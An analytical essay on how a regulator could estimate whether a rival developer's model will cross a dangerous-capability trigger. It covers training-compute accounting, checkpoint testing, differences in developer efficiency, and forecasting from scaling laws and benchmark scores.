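Suppose GPT-5 had crossed a trigger for coding ability. A rule that halted every run with at least as much compute as GPT-5 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which was worse at coding. A regulator who had tested GPT-4.5, found it safe and cleared all smaller runs would have cleared GPT-5 without testing it.

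Pre-training may have become a better guide again since then. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models before post-training, measured on its own code. Lower values mean better predictions. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart, which suggests that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pre-training. Scores improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Some of the pattern could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured log-perplexity, though Zvi doubts this. Epoch had predicted in 2025 that total training compute would return to its earlier, faster growth, but thought the growth might come from either pre-training or reinforcement learning.

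People also disagree about what belongs in the total. Epoch's database includes the pre-training of any earlier model that a developer built on, and records fine-tuning separately. Leaving out fine-tuning made little difference when post-training was 1% of the total, but Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, notes that post-training's share may not stay small as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

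Synthetic data, text that one model writes for another to learn from, raises a harder question. Epoch asks whether the compute for a small model should include the training of the larger model that wrote its data. The same question arises with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Take a sixth developer, F, with these hypothetical figures:

| What the total includes | F's total (10²⁶ FLOP) |
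|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 2 |
| Also reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Also generating the synthetic data | 3.5 |
| Also training the larger model that wrote the data | 13.5 |

A's pre-training took 10 × 10²⁶ FLOP. F's run looks far smaller than A's on the first three counts and larger on the last. F's small model learned from a larger model that took much more compute to train, so leaving out the larger model's compute makes the small one look less capable than it may be. But if F uses the larger model to teach ten small ones, adding its full training compute to each counts the same operations ten times.

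These totals exclude compute spent when people use the model. A reasoning model can do better with more time to work on a problem, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says its measure misses the "drastic increase in capabilities" from this kind of reasoning. The totals also exclude failed experiments. According to Epoch, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once those are counted, even though its final training run was smaller.

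I would not try to settle on one correct total.

 A regulator would learn more by asking each developer for the parts separately and comparing them with the same parts of A's run.

### Runs that are still under way

For an unfinished run, the regulator needs to know how much compute the developer has used so far and how much it plans to use. The regulator can estimate the compute used from the chips and the start date, but it cannot work out the developer's plans from information about hardware.

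Hardware shows how soon a run could finish. Barnett distinguishes the total number of operations from hardware capacity, the number that a developer's chips can perform each second. Suppose C, D and E each have a cluster that performs 10²⁰ useful operations per second, roughly the output of 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips running 16-bit operations at 40% utilisation. C would finish its planned pre-training in about 46 days, E in 103 and D in 125. A developer that doubled its cluster could halve the time, so the regulator would want to know about new chips as well as new runs.

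An outsider's estimate of compute spent is no more precise for an unfinished run than for a finished one. C has spent 0.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but even an outsider with a confident estimate could say only that the figure was probably between 0.13 and 1.2 × 10²⁷. C would have barely passed D at the low end of that range and overtaken A at the high end.

Testing checkpoints avoids much of this uncertainty. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for tests at every doubling of compute, while Anthropic had committed to tests at every fourfold increase, according to *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*. D has used 0.12 × 10²⁷, so the doubling rule would require tests at 0.24, 0.48 and 0.96 × 10²⁷ before pre-training ended. The fourfold rule would require only the test at 0.48 × 10²⁷, leaving D to train for another 83 days without one. Even under the doubling rule, the last two tests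 would be 56 days apart. After another developer's model crosses the trigger, a regulator might reasonably ask for tests every few weeks, although thorough elicitation is slow and expensive.

If a checkpoint shows the ability, the regulator knows that model has it. If it doesn't, the result is weak evidence unless the testers first gave the checkpoint some post-training, because a model fresh from pre-training may be unable to use tools or follow a long task. The testers could also run the same tests on A's old checkpoints. If A's model, after brief post-training, could already break into the network at 0.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, C's current checkpoint needs testing at once. If the ability appeared only near the end of A's run, the regulator should expect a clean result from C today whether or not C's finished model will be dangerous.

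Log-perplexity is a less demanding check between full tests, and Microsoft has shown that two developers can measure it in the same way. It tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data, with the same method of dividing text into tokens, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator with such scores could follow C's pre-training without estimating its compute. But it could not tell from the scores how dangerous the model was, since OpenAI says nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level.

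## How much developers differ at the same training compute

A and B have each used about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training. B's finished model would probably be about as capable as A's if the two companies had the same algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. But efficiency differs between developers because their data, designs and post-training differ. A run's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by a factor for efficiency. If B is half as efficient as A, B's 10²⁷ operations are equivalent to 5 × 10²⁶ of A's.

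Many estimates of AI progress ignore these differences. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho writes that one of his earlier papers implicitly assumed all developers' methods were equally good at any given time, which he now calls "clearly false". Mertens and colleagues tried to measure the differences.

### How the regression works

The 809 language models they studied came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and all had scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They corrected the scores for lucky guesses and converted them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.1 and 90% has 2.2. Raw scores flatten out as they approach 0% or 100%, but log-odds rise by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute.

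They then fitted this equation to the data:

log-odds = constant + slope × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

- The slope is the rise in log-odds when compute grows tenfold. For all 809 models it is 0.789, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%.
- The period effect captures improvements that developers share. The study has three release periods and measures the later two against the earliest.
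- The developer effect is the consistent advantage of one company's models over another's, after allowing for compute and release period. Ten major developers have their own effects, and small developers serve as the baseline.
- The model effect is whatever remains, such as specialisation, unusual fine-tuning, luck or a mistake in the data.

A regulator can't do much with an effect in log-odds, but it is easy to convert into a compute factor, the number of times more compute that would produce the same improvement. Multiplying compute by M adds slope × log₁₀(M) to the log-odds. Setting this equal to the effect and solving for M gives

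compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ slope)

Microsoft's effect, for example, is 1.407. Dividing by 0.789 gives 1.78, and 10 to the power of 1.78 is about 60, so a typical small developer would need about 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to reach the same score. The effect for the last period is 0.692. By the same calculation, shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

### Why compute explains the frontier but not the gap between A and B

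The study's main findings seem to contradict each other until one looks at what each compares.

| Finding | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier | The parts that add up to the score of the best model of its time |
| Developer effects explain 14–18% of performance differences | Scores across the whole set of models |
| Some developers are up to 61 times as efficient as others | The highest developer effect with that of small developers |
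| Models from one developer differ by a factor of 41 | The 90th and 10th percentiles of model effects among major developers |

The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. By the study's figures, compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two, which should have added 2.9 by itself. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3. The model effect subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected for its compute, based on OpenAI's other models. Differences in efficiency between developers can therefore be as large as a factor of 61 and still contribute little to frontier progress, because compute grew by so much more.

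The regulator, by contrast, is comparing A and B, which used the same compute, so compute can't explain any difference between their models. Even across all five developers, planned compute differs by a factor of only 1.5. At the study's slope, that difference corresponds to 0.14 in log-odds, or three to four percentage points for a model scoring around 50%.

Differences in efficiency would matter more. One measure of them is the efficiency spread, the standard deviation of effective compute, in factors of ten, among models with the same training compute. If model effects follow a bell curve, a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles implies a spread of about 0.63. A model one standard deviation above average then performs as if it had 4.3 times as much compute, which would raise a score of 50% to about 62%. With a spread that wide, the regulator can learn almost nothing about which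 rival will have the most capable model from ranking them by planned compute.

Compute is still good evidence about much smaller developers. A company with 1% of A's compute would need a model more than three standard deviations above average for its compute to match a typical model of A's size.

The figure of 0.63 is only a rough guide to frontier runs. Mertens and colleagues assigned many fine-tuned models the training compute of their base model, so a score gap between two versions of the same base model counts as a difference in efficiency. Two flagship models might differ less than the figure suggests. But extra compute improves scores less among large models, so the same score gap corresponds to a larger compute factor.

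### Developer by developer

Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on the 61 most compute-intensive models from major developers. The slope is 0.467, compared with 1.096 for the 61 least compute-intensive models. The table gives the developer effects from the regression on the most compute-intensive models, and the compute factors calculated from them. DeepSeek, Qwen (part of Alibaba) and 01.AI are Chinese developers.

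| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Efficiency relative to Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2.830 | 0.284 | 52 |
| OpenAI | 2.726 | 0.346 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 2.612 | 0.329 | 18 |
| Microsoft | 2.485 | 0.101 | 9.5 |
| Google | 2.447 | 0.216 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek | 2.434 | 0.201 | 7.4 |
| 01.AI | 2.321 | 0.209 | 4.2 |
| Qwen | 2.080 | 0.078 | 1.3 |
| Meta | 2.028 | 0.183 | 1 |

At face value, xAI is 1.7 times as efficient as OpenAI and 2.9 times as efficient as Anthropic. If that were right, a model crossing the trigger at any of these three developers would be fairly strong evidence about the other two at similar compute, but much weaker evidence about Meta.

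The standard errors don't support such a precise reading. They are in log-odds, so they too have to go through the conversion. OpenAI's standard error of 0.346 becomes 0.74 factors of ten, which means the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five or six. To compare two developers exactly, one would also need to know how far their errors move together, which the study doesn't report. Treating the errors as independent and the slope as exact gives these 95% ranges:

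- xAI and Anthropic: anywhere from Anthropic being 23 times as efficient to xAI being nearly 200 times as efficient.
- xAI and Meta: xAI is ahead by somewhere between 2 and about 1,400 times.

The true ranges could be narrower, because all these effects share a baseline and their errors are probably correlated. But the slope is also uncertain, and lowering it by one standard error, to 0.351, without changing the effects would raise the gap between xAI and Meta from 52 to about 190. With only ten developers, standard errors of this kind also tend to be too small.

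The regulator therefore can't use the table to rank xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, or to conclude that they are within a factor of three of each other. The table is some evidence that xAI got more from its compute than Meta did, but the size of that gap is unknown.

The estimates are fragile, as the regression's baseline, Nvidia, shows. Even Meta, which has the lowest effect in the table, is 2.028 above Nvidia, meaning it was about 22,000 times as efficient. Yet Nvidia has the highest effect in the regression on 809 models. One or two unusual Nvidia models are a more likely explanation than a real 22,000-fold gap. The frontier companies may also have few models in the data. Mertens and colleagues normally estimated a separate effect only for companies with more than three models, but they included OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic because their models are well known.

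xAI comes top of the table, but Epoch AI judges in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. This is another reason to distrust the order.

### When a wrong compute figure looks like skill

If someone records a model's training compute as ten times its true value, the model will seem to have needed ten times as much compute to reach its score, and its developer will look inefficient. A regression can't separate this kind of error from a real difference in efficiency.

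For 16 models without published figures, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and above the top of the rough range for GPT-6 Astra, which came out a year and a half later.

If GPT-4.5 used an eighth of the recorded compute, it was eight times as efficient as the study implies. At the slope of 0.789, that difference equals 0.7 in log-odds, more than half of the 1.3 that the model effect subtracted. Compute would still account for 2.2 of the total rise of 2.5. The error would change the conclusion about OpenAI's efficiency much more than it would change the finding that compute drove progress at the frontier.

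The study's figure for DeepSeek V3, 10^25.8 or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seems to be wrong for a different reason. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and Mertens and colleagues appear to have counted all of them. With V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the full count gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. The lower figure fits Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, since R1's total should be at least as high as V3's.

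If all of DeepSeek's large models had the same error and nothing else in the regression changed, correcting it would raise DeepSeek's effect from 2.43 to about 2.99 and move DeepSeek from sixth place in the table to first.

It also weakens one of the study's checks. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect models, which made DeepSeek V3 the best model of the last period. Compute remained the largest contributor to frontier progress, adding 1.5 in log-odds. But if Epoch's figure for R1 replaced the study's figure for V3 and the slope stayed the same, compute would account for only about 0.55 of the 1.8 rise. The conclusion that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance therefore depends heavily on closed models whose compute is known only to their developers.

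### Reasoning models

The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because its data don't include the compute they use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added them back, the shares of variation stayed the same, but frontier progress depended somewhat less on compute. The gap matters because every model that set a new record between October 2024 and late 2025 on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) was a reasoning model.

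Ho and colleagues combine results from 38 benchmarks for 179 models into one scale, so reasoning models can be compared with older ones. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its "high" setting. To relate these scores to compute, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. On average, the score rose by 0.168 each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7).

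The same conversion as before, with e in place of 10, turns the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 into a compute factor:

e^((2.65 − 2.09) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 28

By this measure, GPT-5 had about 28 times the effective compute of GPT-4.5, but the factor could be anything from 16 to more than 100 because the slopes of the three Llama generations ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the difference in efficiency would be even larger than the difference in effective compute. Some of the gain came from letting GPT-5 reason for longer when it answered.

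Both models came from OpenAI, about six months apart. Even a regulator that knows a company well shouldn't assume that the company's next model will be as capable for its training compute as the last one.

A rough comparison of companies in 2026 suggests a much smaller gap. Epoch's Capabilities Index applies the method of Ho and colleagues to newer models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. According to estimates cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or 15 points for a tenfold increase. The two-point gap therefore corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in effective compute.

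Fable 5.1's training compute isn't public, so this doesn't show that the two companies are equally efficient. If Anthropic used half as much compute as OpenAI, it was about 1.5 times as efficient. If Anthropic used twice as much, OpenAI was about 2.7 times as efficient. Competing companies also have an incentive to keep training a model until it matches its best rivals, so released flagships may be closer in capability than untested runs that used equal compute.

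*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones to estimate how high a score developers can reach from a given amount of pre-training with current post-training methods. It fits a curve near the top of the range of scores instead of through the middle. This suits a regulator better because, to avoid missing a dangerous model, the regulator has to consider how capable B's model could be if B's post-training goes well, and an average would understate that.

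### Where the differences come from

Data may matter more than model design. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The experimenters trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and better recipes to using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer with a conventional design could still be far ahead because of its data.

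The experimenters' largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of A's. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can train on a lot of poor text without harm. They also didn't test synthetic data or data bought from specialists, the kinds a rival would find hardest to copy.

A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares Gopher, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, three families of larger models. Each family's developer used a fixed recipe across several sizes. The families differ by a factor of ten or more in the compute needed to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. None of them used distillation.

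The compute saved by a better model design can grow with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without well-known innovations to see how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than a factor of two, and the saving was about the same at every size they tried. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was an exception. The older LSTM design needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target, which takes a larger run.

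Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the larger runs of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which bring larger benefits as compute grows. The extrapolation is very long, as their largest model had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version of the paper for extrapolating its results across five orders of magnitude.

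If A and B both use the Transformer, it doesn't explain a difference between them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that measured progress depends on the method chosen for comparison. The advantage of mixture-of-experts Transformers over LSTMs grows with compute, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of about two. The regulator is comparing A's methods with B's, and a large gain over the methods of 2012 is little evidence of how much A's and B's methods differ.

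A new method of this kind could still separate them, and tests on small models might not reveal the difference. Suppose A's and B's recipes do equally well at 10²⁴ FLOP, but each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.6 to A's log-odds and only 0.5 to B's. At 10²⁷ FLOP, A is ahead by 0.3, and B would need four times as much compute to catch up.

The regression in the Mertens study can't show whether the gap between developers changes with training compute, because it gives every developer the same slope. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the slope changed over time. Their estimates rose slightly, but were too imprecise to distinguish a real change from chance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists a weakness of current data, the assumption that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, and calls for estimates at several scales.

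Distillation and synthetic data can also make a developer look efficient. This may partly explain Microsoft's high factor, since its small Phi models relied on synthetic data. Epoch AI guesses that learning from a stronger model's output can reduce the compute needed several-fold for a broad range of abilities, and by much more for a narrow one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.8% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, close to R1's 97.3%, but it scored 49.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%.

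Epoch doubts that distillation and other savings together can make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute, though it doesn't rule this out. Its judgement is about broad ability at the frontier. If the trigger covers a single skill, such as breaking into networks, a developer with much less compute than A may have a better chance of reaching it.

Post-training is the least measured of these sources, although according to Epoch AI, reasoning methods alone saved roughly as much compute on some benchmarks as the switch to the Transformer. It matters most for B, whose post-training is still under way. B's post-training methods could turn out better or worse than A's, and B may not know which until it tests the result. To narrow its estimate of B's efficiency, the regulator should ask what post-training B plans and how much similar training improved B's previous model.

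## Predicting one developer's models from other developers' results

If nobody has yet run the trigger test on B's model, the regulator has to predict the result from other information. It may know B's training compute or have the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, such as academic exams and programming problems. Predicting from compute requires an assumption about B's efficiency, which outsiders rarely know, but benchmark scores already reflect that efficiency. Researchers have had much more success predicting from benchmark scores.

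### From ordinary scores to harder tasks

A standard scaling law describes one family of models, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, which share a training recipe. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to combine many families. They call the result an observational scaling law because it predicts complex abilities from simple observable quantities, such as scores on standard benchmarks. The method has four steps:

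1. Collect scores. Ruan and colleagues took 77 base models (models fresh from pre-training) from 21 families. They used eight benchmarks, including MMLU, an academic exam, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.
2. Reduce the scores to a few numbers. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, so a few weighted combinations of scores, called principal components, hold most of the information. One component, roughly general ability, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding one for reasoning and one for programming brings the total to about 97%.
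3. Relate the components to compute within each family. The general component rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the line explains more than 90% of the variation inside a family (R² above 0.9).
4. Fit an S-shaped curve from the three components to a harder task.

Two equations summarise the last two steps:

component = family's slope × log(training compute) + family's intercept

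score on harder task = S-curve(weights × components + constant)

Compute doesn't appear in the second equation. A regulator can therefore use it for a model whose training compute is secret.

In most of their tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and used it to predict the other 30. The components predicted performance on word puzzles and Persian questions much better than compute did. They also predicted arithmetic performance better, in a test with a lower compute cut-off.

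Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well models carry out multi-step tasks as agents. They held out the top tenth of models on each of two agent benchmarks, and their predictions were close to the actual scores. The predictions relied heavily on programming scores. This result is the most relevant to a hacking trigger, but the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

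Ruan and colleagues ran a stronger test in September 2024, when they applied the fitted formulas they had published that May to 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas were still more accurate than predictions based on compute, although one forecast for mathematics problems was somewhat off.

### Where a new family's line sits

The first equation has a slope and an intercept for each family, and Ruan and colleagues estimate both from that family's own models. Results from other families can show which intercepts are common, but not which one a new family has.

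The table compares actual MMLU scores from the study with predictions from a straight line through the results of two models in Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The line plots the log-odds of the MMLU score against the logarithm of compute. The number in a model's name gives its parameters in billions.

| Model | Training compute (10²³ FLOP) | Predicted MMLU score | Actual score |
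|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 72B | 13 | 78% | 77% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 | 75% | 70% |
| Falcon 180B | 38 | 84% | 70% |
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 | 69% | 31% |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 43% | 58% |

The line predicts the largest Qwen1.5 model well but overestimates or underestimates most of the others. BLOOM and Phi-2 are extreme cases. BLOOM was trained on many languages. Phi-2 was trained partly on synthetic data, and its compute total leaves out the compute used to generate that data.

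A regulator can also measure the gap in compute. Qwen1.5's line reaches Falcon 180B's score at about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, a ninth of what Falcon used. Ruan and colleagues convert all their models to a common scale this way, with Llama 2 as the reference family. A regulator could use A's family as the reference to estimate how much compute A would need to match B's model, but only after seeing B's scores.

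Earlier models from B would help to place its line, provided B kept its recipe. Qwen 72B and Qwen1.5 72B used the same compute and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other on MMLU. But knowing the developer isn't enough if the new run has a different purpose. Meta's LLaMA 65B and CodeLlama 34B used similar amounts of compute but scored 64% and 55% on MMLU. CodeLlama had extra training on code, and it solved 48% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 23% for LLaMA.

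Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, treat the unknown intercept as a random quantity and estimate how much it varies. They fitted this model to 285 language models from 170 families:

skill = family effect + a × log(model size) + b × log(training data) + interaction between size and data

They estimate four skills: mathematics, following instructions, common sense, and logical and linguistic reasoning. The family effect is a latent variable, meaning that they infer it from scores rather than observe it directly. Unlike Ruan and colleagues, they give all families the same slopes, so scores from one model are enough to start estimating the skills of the rest of its family.

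Before anyone has scored a model from a new family, the best guess is that the family is average. The family effect has a standard deviation of 1 on each skill's scale. The slopes that Cai and colleagues report imply that a family one standard deviation above average in mathematics, common sense or reasoning performs as if it had roughly five or six times as much compute, assuming the extra compute goes equally to model size and training data. The Mertens regression implies a similar factor of 4.3. The agreement is reassuring because the two studies use different methods, but both rely heavily on open models much smaller than A's.

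The slopes also show that performance in mathematics improves more with additional training data than with a proportional increase in model size, whereas common sense depends more on size. Two runs with equal compute can therefore differ in mathematics because one developer trained a smaller model on more text.

### Leaving a developer out

To test how well other developers' results predict one developer's models, a researcher should remove that developer's models from the data, predict them from the rest, and repeat this for each developer. Most published tests are easier. Ruan and colleagues held out larger or stronger models but often left smaller ones from the same family in the fit. Their later test on 20 new models is closer because some came from new families, but the researchers already had ordinary benchmark scores for those models.

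Cai and colleagues withheld the largest version of several models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, but kept smaller versions. They calculated a 95% prediction interval for each score, and nearly all the intervals contained the true score. The intervals were narrow on most benchmarks but wide on GPQA's science questions and on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Most of the width came from variation that size, data and family don't explain, so collecting more results from other developers would do little to narrow the intervals.

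The scores in the Ruan study allow a small version of the missing test. Five general-purpose models from different developers (LLaMA 30B, Qwen 14B, Gemma 7B, Falcon 40B and BLOOM) used between 2.4 and 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Predicting each model's MMLU score as the average of the other four gives errors of 3, 15, 13, 1 and 31 percentage points, with a typical error (root mean square) of 17. Without BLOOM, the typical error falls to 6. With so few models, the result depends mostly on whether an unusual developer is among them, and a regulator can't know in advance whether B is unusual.

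Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) directly compared compute with scores, using 38 models and the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted curves to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. Later groups could include new model families, but the split was by date, so this isn't a clean test of unseen developers either.

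Predicting scores on one benchmark from a general component based on the others gave a typical error of 6.8 percentage points. The typical error was 8.0 points when predicting from Elo ratings, which rank models by people's preferences between pairs of answers, 10.2 points from training compute, and 14.6 points from release date.

The comparison probably overstates how well compute would predict capabilities in practice. Pimpale and colleagues had usable compute figures for the models in their study and adjusted them for models trained on unusually large amounts of data. A regulator estimating B's compute from press reports about chips would have another source of error.

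### Forecasting the frontier by date

Pimpale and colleagues also wanted to predict the best score that any model would reach by a given date. They compared six methods. Each starts from compute or release date, then predicts the benchmark score directly or goes through Elo or the general component. These are the typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points:

| Route | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
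|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the general component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date is a better predictor here than it was for models in general, probably because it reflects improvements in both compute and methods at the frontier. There were few frontier models to test, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the table is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

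For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date to predict Elo and Elo to predict the benchmark score, since release dates and Elo ratings are public for almost all leading models. They chose three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Cybench (cybersecurity problems) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering). They assumed simple tools and prompts for the low-elicitation forecast and based the high-elicitation forecast on the best publicly reported results. RE-Bench had no public high-elicitation data.

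| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Date for a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.0, the level of human experts, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The last column uses high elicitation where it is available, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

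The software forecast depends heavily on elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools Pimpale and colleagues used, and 62% with the best public ones. The gap is smaller for Cybench, which they think is because people had put less work into that benchmark.

Later findings made the SWE-bench forecast hard to judge. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the benchmark. At least 59% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly could still score around 84%, below the forecast of 87%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so a score of 90% might partly reflect memorization.

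The forecasts also assume that Elo ratings rise steadily over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A straight line fitted partly to the slower period will tend to forecast too little progress. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method could underestimate progress because it left out the gains from reasoning models. The interval for RE-Bench covers nearly eight years, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

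Even a perfect forecast of this kind would only predict when some developer was likely to reach a score, and after A's crossing the regulator already knows that one has. The regulator needs B's own scores to find out whether B is next.

### A common scale

Developers rarely report the same set of benchmarks, which makes their models hard to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, deals with this by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together:

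expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The benchmark's steepness determines how quickly scores change around that point. Two models can be compared on the same scale without having taken the same tests, as long as other models have taken both sets of tests.

Suppose three benchmarks have difficulties of 140, 150 and 160 and a steepness of 0.15, and B's model scores 90%, 68% and 32% on them. Solving the equation for capability gives about 155 for each benchmark. If A's model is at 158, the gap is 3 points. The previous section estimated that capability rises 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so A is ahead by a factor of about 1.6 in effective compute. The regulator doesn't need to know how much compute B used to work this out.

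Real scores would rank models less consistently than these do. In the five-model comparison above, Falcon 40B had the highest score on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test, and the second lowest on MMLU. A regulator should therefore ask for scores on several tests.

A single index number also hides specialisation. CodeLlama would look weaker than LLaMA on an index dominated by general knowledge, but it was much better at programming. For a trigger about hacking, the regulator would want to see the programming score separately.

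What a general component measures is also somewhat uncertain. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for model size. If that factor reflected only size, the regulator would learn little from B's benchmark scores that it could not learn from B's size.

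Model size and compute don't seem to explain all the differences in models' benchmark scores. Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models in which a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, but model size explained only 25% of the variation in that factor. BLOOM scored 31% on MMLU and Qwen1.5 14B scored 69%, though they used similar amounts of compute.

Kearns's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that principal components treat all the variation in scores as ability, including the effects of odd wording or a strict answer format. In his own statistical model, a language model's size influences a few underlying skills, those skills influence its scores, and each task has a separate error. He reports that this predicted held-out tasks better than an observational scaling law did. Those tasks were also multiple-choice reasoning, so the result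 doesn't show that his method could predict performance on a network intrusion.

### Where prediction breaks down

Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow. Ruan and colleagues found that several of these followed a smooth but steep S-curve once the data included enough models to fill the gaps between points. They could often predict the rise from models that scored only slightly above chance. One task, writing words in phonetic symbols, fitted less well, possibly because no ordinary benchmark covered the skill.

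There may be no models that score slightly above chance on a trigger test. Suppose A's model is at 160 on the index and succeeds in 60% of attempts, while the best earlier model, at 155, failed all 20 of its attempts. B's model is at 157. Twenty failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%, and an S-curve through that point and A's predicts a 28% success rate for B's model. A curve through A's point that is three times as steep fits the data just as well and predicts 3%. The regulator would therefore be unsure whether B's model is dangerous, even if it knew the model's general capability exactly.

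Adding easier tasks would help testers estimate the curve, because weaker models would then score above zero. If the full test is breaking into a network, testers could also record whether each model finds the weak machine, gains a foothold and moves to a second machine.

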